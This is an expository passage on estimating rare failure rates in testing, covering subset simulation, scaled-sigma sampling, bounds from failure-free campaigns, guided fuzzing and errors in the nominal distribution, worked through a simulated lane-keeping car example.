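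Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. In the setting that was easiest to check, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, including training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not from one in 5 million.

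### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation avoids importance weights by breaking a rare failure into a series of more common events. For the lane-keeping car, the tester starts with 1,000 runs in nominal wind and keeps the 100 that end furthest from the centre, all more than about 0.27 m away. The tester then makes small random changes to their gusts, favouring gusts more likely in nominal wind and accepting a change only if the car still ends beyond 0.27 m. This produces 1,000 new runs that represent the nominal-wind runs ending beyond 0.27 m.

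About a tenth of the new runs end beyond 0.43 m, and the tester uses these to start the next round. Three more rounds move the threshold to 0.55 m, 0.65 m and 0.74 m. Of the runs that end beyond 0.74 m, about 68% also pass the limit of 0.75 m. The failure rate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.68 = 6.8 in a million

This takes about 6,000 runs. The new runs resemble the ones they came from, so they contain less information than 6,000 independent runs would. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples in each round can make the result very inaccurate.

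The method, like a search guided by the safety margin, would do little to find the faulty code behind the car's sensor filter. Some of the practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed at the car maker said they already used similar techniques but found scenarios with many variables a major limitation.

### Scaled-sigma sampling

Sun and colleagues developed scaled-sigma sampling to estimate the failure rates of circuits. The tester measures the failure rate at several stress levels, fits a curve to the results and extends the curve back to the nominal level. The method uses only the share of runs that fail at each level, so it has no importance weights that could collapse.

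For normally distributed disturbances, we can get a suitable curve from the formula for the tail of a normal distribution:

ln P(k) = α + β ln k − γ/k²

As before, k multiplies the standard deviation, and α, β and γ are numbers to fit. At k = 1, ln k is zero, so ln P is α − γ.

The lane-keeping car fails in 0.27% of runs at k = 1.5, 2.4% at k = 2 and 13.4% at k = 3. The curve through these three points has α = −1.54, β = 0.62 and γ = 10.41. At k = 1, the curve gives a failure rate of 6.5 in a million, within 5% of the true rate.

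This calculation uses the exact failure rates. If the rates were instead measured from 10,000 runs at each level, chance variation would typically put the answer off by a factor of about three. The estimate would still be useful, because 30,000 runs in nominal wind would have only an 18% chance of producing any failure.

The larger risk is that the system behaves differently at the nominal level than at the amplified levels. Suppose the tester scales the wind and the sensor noise together, and the car has the faulty code that runs only after the filter accepts 20 readings. This fault causes about 400 failures per million runs under nominal conditions. At k = 1.5 it causes fewer than 20 per million, while the wind causes 2,700. The tester would see a smooth curve and predict about 7 failures per million under nominal conditions, about 60 times too few. Running 10,000 nominal tests would expose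 the error, since they would produce about four failures.

### What a clean campaign shows

Many campaigns end without a failure. If a tester does n independent runs in nominal conditions, and each fails with probability P, the chance that all of them pass is

(1 − P)^n ≈ e^(−nP)

If a system fails with probability P on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs drops to 5% when nP is about 3. This gives the 3/n rule of thumb from the section on stressed distributions. A failure rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure in at least 95% of campaigns of n runs. To show that a system fails less than once in a million runs, the tester needs about 3 million runs without a failure.

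The system also has to be considerably safer than the target to be likely to pass such a test. The lane-keeping car fails less than once in 100,000 runs, and 300,000 clean runs would be enough to show it. But the car fails about twice in 300,000 runs on average, so only 13% of such campaigns would have no failures.

If half of the n runs are nominal and half are stressed, the limit is 6/n for any stressed distribution, because the tester can ignore the stressed runs and count only the n/2 nominal ones.

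When every run is stressed, a campaign without failures gives no useful general limit on the nominal failure rate. After n such runs, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate under q is below 3/n. Converting this to a limit on the nominal rate means multiplying it by the largest possible weight, which is 2^50 for doubled wind. After a million runs without failure, the limit would be about 3 billion, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

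The limit is this bad because tests in doubled wind can miss very common failures. Suppose the car's software fails whenever the sum of the squared gusts is less than 60σ², perhaps because it handles calm conditions incorrectly. About 84% of nominal runs would fail. But a million runs in doubled wind would most likely contain no failures, since each run has less than a one in 2 million chance of being calm enough.

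A tester can conclude far more from the same results by assuming more. Suppose the car's final offset is normally distributed and its spread grows in proportion to the wind. Then 1,000 clean runs in doubled wind would show, with 95% confidence, that the limit is at least 2.97 standard deviations away. In nominal wind the spread would be half as large, so the limit would be at least 5.94 standard deviations away and the failure rate would be below about 3 in a billion. This low rate depends almost entirely on the assumptions, so the tester would need separate evidence that they hold.

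### Why guided fuzzing breaks these limits

The 3/n limit assumes that every run has the same chance of failing, whatever happens in the other runs. A guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design. For the lane-keeping car, the fuzzer that saves the most dangerous run starts with a 7 in a million chance of failure, and that chance rises sharply as the car gets closer to failing. If the safety margin is a poor guide to failure, thousands of guided runs may instead repeat much the same safe behaviour.

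Researchers who study program fuzzers have tried to estimate what a campaign misses when it finds no bugs. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) define the residual risk as the probability that the next test reveals a bug. Since nobody knows where the remaining bugs are, they use the probability that the next test reaches new code as an upper limit on this risk. This approach comes from *STADS* (2018), which borrows methods ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen.

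The standard estimate counts the pieces of code that only one test has reached and divides by the number of tests. But one test can reach many new pieces at once. In an example from Lee and Böhme, the 100th test enters a long, rarely used part of a program and raises the count from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached at least one such piece, which gives 3 out of 100. On eight real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth of the standard estimate's.

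Both estimates assume that tests are independent. Guided fuzzing violates this assumption because the chance of discovering a given error increases during the campaign, a problem that Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that estimates designed for blind fuzzing substantially understate the risk in guided campaigns, and proposed new ones to correct for this. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests borrowing another method from ecology, which gives less weight to discoveries that the search was more likely to make. This is similar to importance weighting, but it requires knowing how likely each discovery was.

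These estimates work poorly for closed-loop systems. The lane-keeping controller executes all its code in the first run, so after two runs no code has been reached only once, and the estimated risk is zero. Yet with the wind doubled, the next run has a 2.4% chance of failing. Even a perfect estimate of residual risk would describe only the fuzzer's next test, not how often the system fails in use.

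Guided search can still contribute to a valid risk estimate if the tester separates searching from measuring. O'Kelly's and Lipkis's teams both used a search to build a proposal distribution, then held it constant and drew independent runs from it. The tester can calculate each run's importance weight because the distribution no longer changes.

### Errors in the nominal distribution

All these methods estimate the failure rate under p, so an error in p causes an error in the estimate that more runs can't correct. For the lane-keeping car, a 1% increase in the standard deviation of the gusts raises the failure rate by about 23%. If the tester knows only that the standard deviation is between 0.09 m and 0.11 m, the failure rate could be anywhere from one in 1.7 million to one in 23,000.

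Measuring 200 independent gusts would determine their standard deviation to within about 10%, with 95% confidence, which is a realistic amount of uncertainty. Determining the failure rate to within 10% would take about 90,000 gusts, even if the wind follows a normal distribution exactly. If the distribution is already known, estimating the failure rate to within 10% with the same confidence takes only about 2,000 shifted simulation runs. Once the tester has a good proposal distribution, collecting more wind data makes more sense than running more simulations.

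A tester can check how much the nominal distribution p matters by recalculating the importance weights of the same runs for a different p, without simulating again. For the shifted gusts, raising the nominal standard deviation from 0.1 m to 0.11 m makes the weights more uneven, so the estimate needs nearly three times as many runs for the same precision. About 1,500 saved runs would be enough to estimate the failure rate at both standard deviations with a standard error of 10%.

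The traffic model in O'Kelly and colleagues' study comes from recordings of people driving among other people, and the team acknowledges that such data don't show how people behave around self-driving cars. If drivers leave more room for a self-driving car, or cut in front of it because they expect it to brake, the true accident rate could differ greatly from the estimate, and reweighting can't correct the error. The team argues that an inaccurate p can still lead testers to dangerous scenarios. That is true for falsification, but the probabilities assigned to those scenarios are only as accurate as the traffic model.
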